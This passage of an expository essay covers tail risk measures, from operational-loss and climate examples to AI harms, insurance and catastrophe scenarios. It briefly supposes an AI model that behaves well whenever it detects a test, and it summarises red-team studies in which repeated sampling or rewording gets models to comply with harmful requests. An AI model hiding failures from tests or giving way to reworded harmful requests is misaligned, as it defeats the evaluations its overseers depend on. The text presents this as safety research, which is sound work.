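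VaR_p = u + (β/ξ) × [ (n(1−p)/n_u)^(−ξ) − 1 ].

If ξ is below 1, the average loss beyond this point is finite, and

ES_p = (VaR_p + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

Moscadelli's figures for asset management, the only line with an index clearly above 1, illustrate this. Of his 1,109 losses, 107 were above a threshold of €235,000. The fit gave ξ = 0.85 and β = €314,000, so the 99% VaR of a single loss is €2.4 million and the ES is €16.8 million. The formula also gives a 99.99% VaR of €127 million, although a sample of this size has only about a 10% chance of containing a loss that large.

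The denominator of the ES formula is 1 − ξ, so a small error in ξ causes a large error in ES when ξ is close to 1. The table varies only ξ.

| ξ | Tail index a | 99% VaR, € million | 99% ES, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.85 | 1.18 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 2.6 | 26.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.8 | 56.9 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | infinite |

With 107 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.18. One standard error above the estimate is 1.03, so the data can't rule out an infinite ES. VaR rises by only a third across the table, but it becomes much less stable further out in the tail. For a simple Pareto loss, lowering the index from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the 99.9% VaR from about 5,600 to about 19,300.

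A single observation can determine whether the estimated index is above or below 1. The Hill estimator, another common method, takes the k largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and inverts the result. If the five largest losses are 10, 12, 18, 30 and 100, the estimated index is 1.2. If the largest had been 300, it would be 0.95. Five losses are too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate depends on the largest few losses in bigger samples too.

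*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) builds this uncertainty into ES. For every Pareto model with a finite average, it subtracts from the ES a penalty for fitting the data badly, then takes the highest result. Unless the analyst truncates the models in some way, that result is infinite for any number of observations, because ES grows without limit as the index approaches 1 while the penalty stays finite.

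Extreme value theory can also mistake a finite average for an infinite one. Dutta and Perry, who studied operational losses that US banks reported in 2004, preferred a model called the g-and-h distribution. It starts with a normally distributed number Z and stretches it:

X = ((e^(gZ) − 1) / g) × e^(hZ²/2).

Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, prove that the tail index of the g-and-h distribution is 1/h. Dutta and Perry estimated h at between 0.10 and 0.35, which puts the index between about 3 and 10, so the average is finite.

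The two studies used different data, but the g-and-h distribution's slow approach to its final tail may matter more. With g = 2 and h = 0.2, the tail index is 5, but near the 95% quantile the probability of a larger loss falls as if the index were 0.86. The apparent index is 1.07 near the 99% quantile and still only 1.3 near the 99.9% quantile. An analyst who fitted a Pareto tail above the 95% quantile could therefore conclude that the mean is infinite when it is finite. Degen and colleagues warn that extreme value theory may give inaccurate quantiles for such data. They also find that VaR can penalise diversification at high confidence levels for realistic values of g and h, even though the mean is finite.

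The tail index estimates below 1 are good evidence that losses behave like infinite-mean losses over the range banks have observed, but weaker evidence about how larger losses behave.

### When the cap decides the answer

No real loss is infinite, since a bank can't lose more than it owns and there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a bound or a thinner tail can give varying or even misleading results.

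A Pareto loss with a = 1/2 shows how serious this can be. Suppose that any loss above some cap counts as a loss equal to the cap. As long as the cap is above 10,000, the 99% VaR is 10,000. The 99% ES works out as

ES = 200 × √cap − 10,000.

| Cap | Chance of reaching the cap | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| 10^8 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 2 million |
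| 10^10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 20 million |

ES is finite in every row, but its size depends on the cap. In the last row, half of it comes from a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A record of past losses would almost certainly contain nothing to confirm or correct the figure.

The cap matters less as the index approaches 1. With a = 1, raising the cap from 10^6 to 10^10 increases the 99% ES only from about 1,020 to 1,940. A rough estimate of the largest possible loss may therefore be enough for a line of business with an index of 1, but not for one with an index of 1/2.

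Capping each loss at 10^6 also makes the two measures give opposite results for diversification. The 99% VaR of two independent losses is still 39,999, twice the sum of the separate VaRs, while their ES is about 360,000, or 5% less than the sum of the separate figures. ES is lower because it is subadditive and the cap makes it finite. But the average of the two losses is still more likely than a single loss to exceed any amount up to half the cap. The reduction in ES comes from rare outcomes near the cap, where usually one loss reaches it and the other doesn't. A firm that would fail at much smaller losses gains nothing from this reduction.

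Range value at risk avoids a cap by averaging VaRs only up to some higher level. In this example, averaging from 99% to 99.9% gives 100,000, and averaging from 99% to 99.99% gives 1 million. The result therefore depends on the chosen upper level, as it would on a cap. Moscadelli instead used median shortfall, which is always finite.

### Cirillo and Taleb's transformation

The largest possible loss can sometimes be sensibly estimated. In *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) set this limit at the bank's total value. They call such losses "apparently" infinite-mean because the limit is too remote to show up in the data. They later used the same method for epidemics.

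They start from a loss Y that must lie between L and H and convert it into a loss Z with no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

Suppose H is $100 billion and L is negligible. A loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion, so losses of the size a bank normally records hardly change. A loss of $50 billion becomes $69 billion, one of $99 billion becomes $461 billion, and one of $100 billion becomes infinite. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution, whose ξ may be above 1, to the converted losses and then reverses the formula to get a distribution of the original losses. This distribution can't go beyond H, so its ES is finite.

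Cirillo and Taleb applied this to Moscadelli's estimates, with an upper limit of €100 billion. For a single loss in corporate finance, the 99% VaR was €9.7 million, almost the same as his. The ES was €191 million, compared with his median shortfall of €19 million. Halving the limit to €50 billion left VaR practically unchanged. ES fell only modestly, to €166 million, because the index in this business line is not far below 1.

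They also tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 100 million. The true average was 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, while their method gave 5,922. But they assumed the maximum was known. If the maximum had been 1 billion, the true average would have been about 9,650, and a sample of 1,000 losses could hardly have revealed the difference.

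The method is therefore most useful when the limit, H, comes from reliable knowledge outside the loss data. Corral's objection to the transformation also matters, because the method assumes a shape for the tail just below H that cannot be checked against data.

A bank's total value is a reasonable limit on its owners' losses, since they can't lose more than that. A regulator cares about the losses beyond it, which fall on creditors, customers and other banks. Cirillo and Taleb say that their estimates leave out losses that spread through the financial system. A regulator who capped losses at the bank's value would omit much of the harm that capital requirements are supposed to prevent.

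### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same difficulty in climate policy. Economists usually judge such a policy by its effect on expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) presented what became known as the dismal theorem. It rests on four premises:

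1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If consumption is C, with today's level equal to 1, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, it is worth 4 when consumption has halved and 100 when it has fallen to a tenth. The value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. The size of future damage depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. People can learn about them only from limited data.
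3. This uncertainty makes the tail fatter, even after people have learned all they can from the data. For example, if outcomes follow a normal distribution but its spread is unknown, the best forecast follows Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail.
4. Nothing known in advance rules out damage large enough to bring consumption arbitrarily close to zero.

The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost all of today's consumption to guarantee even a small amount in the future.

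Let D be the damage on a logarithmic scale, so that C = e^(−D). Suppose D has a tail index of 3 and η = 2. Going from D = 10 to D = 11 makes the outcome about 32% less likely but makes an extra unit of C more than seven times as valuable. Each further step therefore adds more to the expected value of that unit than the last.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions. But he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk, and that many uncertain situations don't meet them. For example, suppose the chance that consumption falls below c is c^k, and η measures risk aversion. The value of an extra unit of consumption then has a Pareto tail with an index of k/η. With k = 3, raising η from 2 to 4 lowers the index from 1.5 to 0.75, and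 the expected value goes from finite to infinite.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck rejected the first premise, arguing that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit to grow without limit. Any limit, he argued, makes the expectation finite. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

For instance, suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening and would leave consumption equally likely to be anywhere between zero and today's level. With η = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption after the catastrophe is exactly the Pareto loss with a = 1/2. Capping that value is equivalent to assuming it stops rising once consumption falls to some floor.

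| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Highest value of an extra unit | Expected value of a guaranteed future unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 10^6 | 3 |
| 0.001% | 10^10 | 201 |
| None | unlimited | infinite |

With a floor of 10%, the catastrophe hardly matters. A 10% chance that consumption will halve would raise the expected value to 1.3, so the milder risk would justify more spending, as Pindyck says. With a floor of 0.001%, the catastrophe outweighs almost everything else. Pindyck's limit removes the infinity, but choosing it amounts to judging how much worse near-extinction is than a 90% fall in consumption. Weitzman had already argued that cutting off the tail does not give a safe approximation. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

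Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups. Some challenge the fat tails, some the utility function, and others suggest that the theorem may be irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis. He accepts that the criticisms about fat tails and relevance are formally valid.

The theorem values a guaranteed unit of future consumption, which no climate policy can deliver. A real policy might instead reduce the chance of the catastrophe in the example from 0.1% to 0.05%. With the same utility function, that reduction is worth about 0.37% of today's consumption if the floor is 0.1%, and about 0.60% if the floor is 0.001%. Lowering the floor a hundredfold multiplies the value of the guaranteed unit by 67 but less than doubles the value of this policy, although both values are still infinite if there is no floor.

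## AI failures that can be counted or insured

Some losses from AI have a known maximum, unlike the floor under consumption and the cap on a bank's losses, which were both hard to determine. For example, a toxicity score may run from 0 to 1, and an insurance policy pays no more than its limit. ES is always finite for such losses. A developer can also prompt a language model thousands of times and count how often its replies are harmful, while a bank has to wait a day for each daily loss.

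### A tail guarantee for toxic replies

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, developed a filter that keeps the ES of a model's harm scores below a chosen target. Conformal methods use a sample of cases with known scores to set a cutoff for future cases. The filter works like this:

1. People rate the harm in each reply, and a refusal scores zero. Human ratings are too slow for live use, so a program also gives each reply a machine score, which may disagree with the human one.
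2. The developer collects a calibration sample of prompts, generates a set of replies to each and has people rate them all.
3. For each possible cutoff, the developer discards replies with a machine score at or above it and records the worst human score among the rest. Raising the cutoff lets in more replies, so this worst score can only stay the same or rise.
4. The developer estimates the ES of these worst scores across prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the highest cutoff at which the result is still within the target.
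5. In live use, the model generates replies until one has a machine score below the cutoff.

Suppose the target for the 90% ES is 0.25. At a cutoff of 0.2, the estimated ES is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.014, and adding a 95% margin of 1.645 standard errors gives 0.203. At a cutoff of 0.3, the estimate is 0.23 with a standard error of 0.017, and adding the margin gives 0.258. Both estimates are below the target, but the developer has to choose the cutoff of 0.2 because the other exceeds the target once the margin is added.

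The true ES is then within the target with 95% confidence, however poor the machine score is. If the score is poor, the developer needs a stricter cutoff, so the model has to generate more replies before one passes. The version of the method that discards the fewest replies relies on a large-sample approximation. Two more cautious versions discard more replies but are valid for samples of any size.

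If the 90% ES is at most 0.25, no more than 2.5% of replies can score 1, whereas a 90% VaR of at most 0.25 would allow up to 10%.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 prompts and replies from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 for the average over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. All three versions kept ES within the target on the test prompts. An existing toxicity classifier rated the replies in place of people, and a copy of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can work with biased machine scores, but its performance with human ratings remains untested.

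The guarantee also requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Suppose 1% of calibration prompts are attacks whose replies score 0.9 on average, and the next-worst 9% average 0.15. The 90% ES is 0.225, which meets the target. If attacks grow to 5% of prompts, the ES rises to 0.525. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data to correct for such shifts, but this requires knowing how the prompts have changed.

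### Training against the worst replies

A developer can also train the model itself to avoid the worst replies. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises the average reward of a model's replies, where the reward is a score learned from people's preferences. Many pleasant replies can then offset a vile one. Some safety methods limit the average harm instead, but many harmless replies can still offset a very harmful one.

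Researchers had already used CVaR, another name for ES, to train risk-averse systems in other areas of reinforcement learning. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. The method first trains on every reply in a batch, then gradually narrows to those with the lowest rewards. A model trained only on failures from the start would have little chance to learn what a good reply looks like.

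In the experiments, two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed film reviews and online comments from their openings. The risk-averse versions earned higher rewards than conventionally trained ones, especially on the most negative or toxic openings. For a review that began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid, the conventional model's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model's continuation, which added that the acting "was fantastic and I loved", scored +0.69. The reward measured positive sentiment, so the model improved its tail score by contradicting the review. Minimising the ES of a score helps only if bad scores correspond to actual harm.

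The best confidence level depends on the use, since a medical assistant should be more cautious than a tool for writing fiction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that takes the level as an input. It was trained with a version of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, using a second network to predict the VaR for each prompt and level. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. Feeding the level into the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

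Their objective calculates ES for each prompt and then averages over prompts, which can hide a dangerous prompt. If one prompt in 100 always produces a reply with a harm of 1 and the others never cause harm, the average ES per prompt is 0.01, but the 99% ES of all replies together is 1.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average harm with a condition on the whole distribution of harm. For every level of harm, the new model must be no more likely to exceed it than a reference model is. VaR and ES at every confidence level are then no higher than the reference model's, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. The condition is reassuring only if the reference model is already safe enough.

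### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

These methods provide little information about failures that occur once in a million replies. If the harm score can't exceed 1, such a failure adds at most 0.00001 to a 90% ES, yet a model that answers a billion prompts a day would produce a thousand of them daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast such failures from a small test. A model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses 100 times may still succeed occasionally. They measure the probability q that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, then convert it to a score:

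s = −ln(−ln q).

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score among n prompts rises roughly linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose the highest probability is one in a million (10^(−6)) among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (10^(−4)) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

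| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The highest probability among n prompts is roughly the VaR of q at the level 1 − 1/n, so the 99% VaR here is one in a million. The same curve gives a 99% ES of about 1 in 7,600. If the model answers a million prompts once each, the worst 1%, or 10,000 prompts, should produce about 1.3 harmful replies. Applying the VaR to all 10,000 would give an expected count of only 0.01. But more than 90% of this ES comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, so it depends mostly on the forecast part of the curve.

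Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

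Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any replies, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test counted replies containing a key word. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would produce such a reply in more than half of attempts. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, which is still far fewer than a popular model receives. The forecasts also always assumed prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

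*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

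Testing only one reply per request can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%. The risk also varied with wording. One request had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful reply from Phi-4, while a rewording with the same meaning had a 19% chance.

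Angell and colleagues used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst prompt in a new set. But they had split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the original set and the new one, so the new set consisted mostly of familiar requests in different words. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, think Jones and colleagues' straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in a data set more than the randomness of the model's replies. If so, a forecast of the highest probability may fail when users bring a different mix.

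### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

All of these methods need examples of the harmful behaviour, or a version of the model that produces them. But a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could pass every search for failures, and a catastrophic failure might be too rare to find. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes to calculate the probability of such a failure from the network's internal structure, without needing an example.

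In its example, a network causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. The probability of catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), if the features are independent, and 1% if they always occur together. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related, just as a bank's tail risk depends on whether its positions lose money together.

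Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a test on small language models, in which a method must estimate how often a specific word fragment is the model's top choice. ARC's approach had not yet beaten importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared newer methods on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method from Wu and Hilton could do better because it tended to overestimate. The ranking therefore depended on the penalty, as it did for Gneiting's optimist and pessimist.

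The Alignment Research Center's main advance so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which covers a simple type of neural network. The method tracks an approximate probability distribution through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. According to the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. In some cases it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

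These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates the kind of relationships between features that the method leaves out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists other missing parts, including a way to handle realistic inputs and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, put the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Nobody can yet use this approach to calculate the VaR or ES of a deployed model's failures.

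### One fault, ten thousand claims

To price a policy, insurers need to estimate the size of a loss in money as well as its probability. In 2025, they began to separate the AI losses they could price from those they couldn't. That spring, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover designed by the start-up Armilla, which pays legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

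*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the market can't cover extreme AI losses because there is no stable record from which to set prices and a single disaster could cost more than any one insurer owns. Insurance works best when claims are frequent, limited in size and mostly independent. But thousands of companies may rely on the same AI model, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

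Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. In one case the claims are independent. In the other, each client has a 0.9% chance of a claim of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a fault in a shared model causes every client to claim.

| | Independent claims | With a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $100 million | $100 million |
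| 99% VaR | about $120 million | about $110 million |
| 99% ES | about $130 million | about $1.1 billion |

The shared fault lowers VaR slightly, because the clients have fewer claims of their own and the loss from the fault lies beyond the 99% level. It raises expected shortfall more than eightfold.

Adding clients barely reduces the ES per client when the fault is shared. With 100,000 clients, it falls only from about $110,500 to $108,800, compared with a fall from about $12,800 to $10,800 if claims are independent. Pooling fails here because of the shared fault, even though no single claim exceeds $1 million. In the earlier Pareto examples, it failed because individual losses had no finite average.

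### Who pays above the limit

A limit on each policy makes the insurer's ES finite but not necessarily small. In the example, every claim is limited to $1 million, and the shared fault still costs $10 billion. If the insurer also limits its total payment for any one fault to $500 million, its 99% ES drops from $1.1 billion to about $155 million, but the clients then receive only 5% of their losses when the shared fault occurs.

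A limit keeps the insurer's ES finite even when the client's loss has no finite average, as in the earlier example of capped Pareto losses. If a client's loss in millions of dollars follows the Pareto distribution with a = 1, a limit of $500 million gives the insurer a 99% ES of $261 million, and doubling the limit raises it only to $330 million. The loss above the limit still has an infinite average, and it falls on the client and on the people harmed if the client goes bankrupt.

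AI Frontiers proposes to move some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer would set up a separate company, and investors would put money into it as collateral. The developer would pay them a yearly fee. If a defined AI disaster occurred, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

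AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the fee comes to 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. There are no past disasters from which to estimate the 2%. Leaving aside interest on the collateral, an investor who thought the expected loss was 10% would expect no profit from a 10% fee.

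An investor can lose no more than the stake, so ES can never exceed it. If the 2% expected loss comes from a 2% chance of losing everything, the 97.5% VaR is zero and the 97.5% ES is 80% of the stake. At the 99% level, both measures equal the whole stake. The victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent, because the money is already there.

Defining a disaster is harder. Paying after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would be quick, but a real disaster might not meet the definition. Paying when losses across the whole industry pass some total would make careful developers share the cost of a careless developer's failures.

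AI Frontiers also proposes tying the fee to an independent safety rating, so that safer developers pay less. This could reward precautions that make a disaster less likely, but it would do less to reward those that only make a disaster smaller. A bond that pays out all $500 million of its collateral has the same expected loss whether the damage is $500 million or $500 billion. Its price, like VaR, depends on the chance that losses pass a threshold, but not on how far they exceed it.

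## Catastrophic AI losses: what a tail measure would need

A catastrophe bond stops paying at $500 million, but the harm from an AI disaster can far exceed that. To calculate the VaR or ES of that harm, an analyst needs a unit of loss, a probability distribution, a confidence level and a time horizon. ES also needs a finite average. Trusting the figure requires outcomes to check it against, and a regulator can turn it into a capital requirement only if someone could bear the loss. A bank's trading desk comes close to meeting all these conditions, but an AI catastrophe doesn't.

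### Deaths, dollars and democracy

A bank measures every loss in money. An AI disaster might kill people, destroy property and bring down a government, and there is no agreed way to add these harms together.

Two definitions of catastrophe imply very different conversions between casualties and dollars. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about disasters with more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the two halves of each threshold are equally bad, a casualty is worth $20 million under the first definition and a death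 is worth $100,000 under the second. Nobody meant these as exchange rates, but an analyst who wants a single total has to choose one, and a million deaths would count as $20 trillion at the first rate and $100 billion at the second.

Political harms are even harder to measure. Saeri and colleagues put a lasting authoritarian takeover in the same class as a million deaths, but acknowledge that it might belong in the same class as 100 million deaths.

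One response is to measure each kind of harm separately, as in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. For harms with a proper numerical scale, such as dollars or hours of outage, the method multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure causes harm and by the average severity of that harm. For other harms, it can instead estimate the probability of reaching a stated level of severity. Srivastava would use VaR or ES only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and stress scenarios elsewhere.

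VaR requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, so a five-point severity scale is enough. ES is an average, so the distances between the points on the scale also matter.

### Extinction at the 97.5% level

Counting only deaths gives a clear unit and a maximum loss of about 8 billion. Suppose q is the chance of human extinction over some period and all other outcomes involve much smaller losses. The Basel rules use ES at the 97.5% level, where the tail is the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

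If q is 1%, then 99% of outcomes are ordinary, so VaR is an ordinary loss. Extinction fills 1 percentage point of the tail, so ES is at least

0.01 × 8 billion / 0.025 = 3.2 billion deaths.

VaR and ES are both 8 billion whether the chance of extinction, q, is 3% or 30%, because in both cases every outcome in the tail is extinction. A policy that cut q from 30% to 3% would lower expected deaths from 2.4 billion to 240 million without changing either measure.

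The table gives the part of ES that comes from extinction at several confidence levels. Other deaths could add to any figure below 8 billion.

| Confidence level | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 3% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 8 million | 80 million | 240 million | 2.4 billion |
| 50% | 16 million | 160 million | 480 million | 4.8 billion |
| 90% | 80 million | 800 million | 2.4 billion | 8 billion |
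| 97.5% | 320 million | 3.2 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 99.9% | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |

Extinction, with probability q, contributes q × 8 billion / (1−p) deaths to expected shortfall (ES) until q reaches 1−p, and 8 billion after that. At the 97.5% level, this contribution is therefore 40 times the expected deaths from extinction until q reaches 2.5%, and constant after that.

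Lowering p to 50% would make ES differ between a 3% and a 30% chance of extinction, but half of all outcomes would then count as the tail. VaR would still jump from an ordinary loss to 8 billion, but at q = 50% instead of 2.5%. A regulator would have to know roughly how likely extinction is before choosing a level at which the measure responds to that risk.

The horizon matters just as much. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which gives a 100-year 97.5% ES of 8 billion deaths. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance in any one year would be about 0.03%, and extinction would contribute about 97 million deaths to a one-year ES. The one-year VaR would be an ordinary loss. Banks can base their horizon on how long it takes to sell a position, but people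 have no similar way to exit an AI catastrophe.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues went some way towards a loss distribution with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and had 272 participants from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

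The survey covered 24 AI risks, and experts rated only those they had relevant knowledge of, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, each rater divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks with the most severe expected harm.

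| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the panel's average forecast, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. A 97.5% VaR excludes only the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so it falls in the catastrophic class for every risk in both scenarios. It can't rank the risks or show any benefit from the precautions. An 85% VaR would show some benefit, because the precautions would move the VaR for dangerous capabilities below the catastrophic class.

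The 97.5% ES depends on how bad the catastrophes are, and the survey's top class has no upper limit. ES would be about 1 million deaths if every catastrophe killed just over a million people, and 8 billion if every one killed everybody. The survey answers are compatible with both figures.

The money scale also has a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" classes. In a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" class at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no class.

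Combining the risks would require an estimate of how they depend on each other, which the survey didn't collect. Eighteen of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same events caused all of them, it would be 10%. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

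The probabilities are also open to doubt, because the participants were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting in which subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best general forecasters did. They also cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, under a stricter definition of around 800 million deaths. With that death toll, the lowest estimate contributes 3.2 million deaths to a 97.5% ES and the highest contributes 112 million, while VaR would be an ordinary loss under either.

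### Writing the disasters down first

Experts can assign probabilities only to events that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this a deeper problem than missing data, because nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause a disaster. They also warn of what Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

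Their model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. One year, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium over named parts of the city. Nothing like this had happened, but the insurers could produce an estimate because they knew which buildings and workers they covered there.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One group writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The first group multiplies the frequency by the cost, adds the result to the total for earlier scenarios and publishes it, then repeats the process with a new scenario. Separating the groups is meant to prevent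 a scenario's vividness from raising the estimate of its probability, since the underwriters can give a frightening scenario a very low frequency.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the underwriters have assessed three scenarios, no two of which can happen in the same year.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | 1% | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
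| Engineered epidemic | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Collapse of several industries | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

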